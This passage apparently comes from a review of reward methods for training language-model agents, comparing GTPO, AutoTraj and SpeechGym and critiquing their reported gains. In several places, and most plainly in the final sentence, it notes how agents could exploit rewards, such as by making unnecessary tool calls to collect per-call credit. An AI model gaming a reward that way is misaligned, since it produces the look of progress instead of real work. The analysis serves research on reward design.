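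On five sets of mathematics problems, a model trained with GTPO solved 51.3% on average, compared with 49.8% for GRPO. A separate test on two of the sets measured the contribution of each component:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.86% |
| With separate rewards for turns | 46.18% |
| With discounting as well | 45.29% |
| With partial credit as well (full GTPO) | 46.86% |

Partial credit added about 1.6 points to the version with discounting. But the full method was only 0.7 points better than separate turn rewards alone, and Ding and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs. Also, a program with one incorrect condition may closely resemble a correct solution and still give a useless answer.

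In *Guided by Trajectories*, Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on pairs of attempts, using the pairwise loss. To create the pairs, their method, AutoTraj, has a language model rewrite a poor attempt at a problem, then ranks the new version above the original if it meets a quality standard. The standard requires a correct answer and favours text that is short, unrepetitive and free of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps".

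The reward model scores each attempt as a whole, not step by step. AutoTraj adds this score only if the answer earns some credit, so good reasoning earns nothing when the answer is completely wrong. The score therefore helps distinguish between successful attempts but cannot guide an agent to its first success.

AutoTraj averaged 34.4% on nine sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, compared with 32.0% for Tool-Star, the next-best method. On four of these sets, removing the trajectory reward reduced the average from 35.0% to 29.0%. Most of that drop came from one set of only 30 competition problems, where the score fell from 23.3% to 3.3% (from seven correct answers to one). Scores on the other three sets fell by an average of 1.3 points, so the typical benefit may be much smaller than 6 points.

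The repaired attempts in these pairs may differ from the originals in style as well as quality, so the reward model could learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote the repairs instead of the quality of the attempt. AutoTraj's answers averaged 251 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for Tool-Star. Gong and colleagues interpret this as more efficient reasoning, but a reward that favours brevity would also lead to shorter answers.

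### When every attempt fails

GTPO gives no partial credit if a group contains no correct attempt. GRPO learns nothing from such a group either, because all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. This is the same problem as a SORS buffer full of ties, but it can occur separately for each question, so an agent may get useful feedback on easy questions and none on hard ones.

*SpeechGym* (2026), which presents a training environment for voice agents, breaks these ties with a hand-designed reward. Each successful tool call adds 0.1 and each failed call subtracts 0.1, and the outcome reward still comes at the end. Four failed attempts that would all have scored zero might score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, so the agent can learn from the differences before it ever completes the task. But the reward relies on the designer's assumption that successful tool calls indicate progress, and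 an agent can also collect it by making unnecessary calls.
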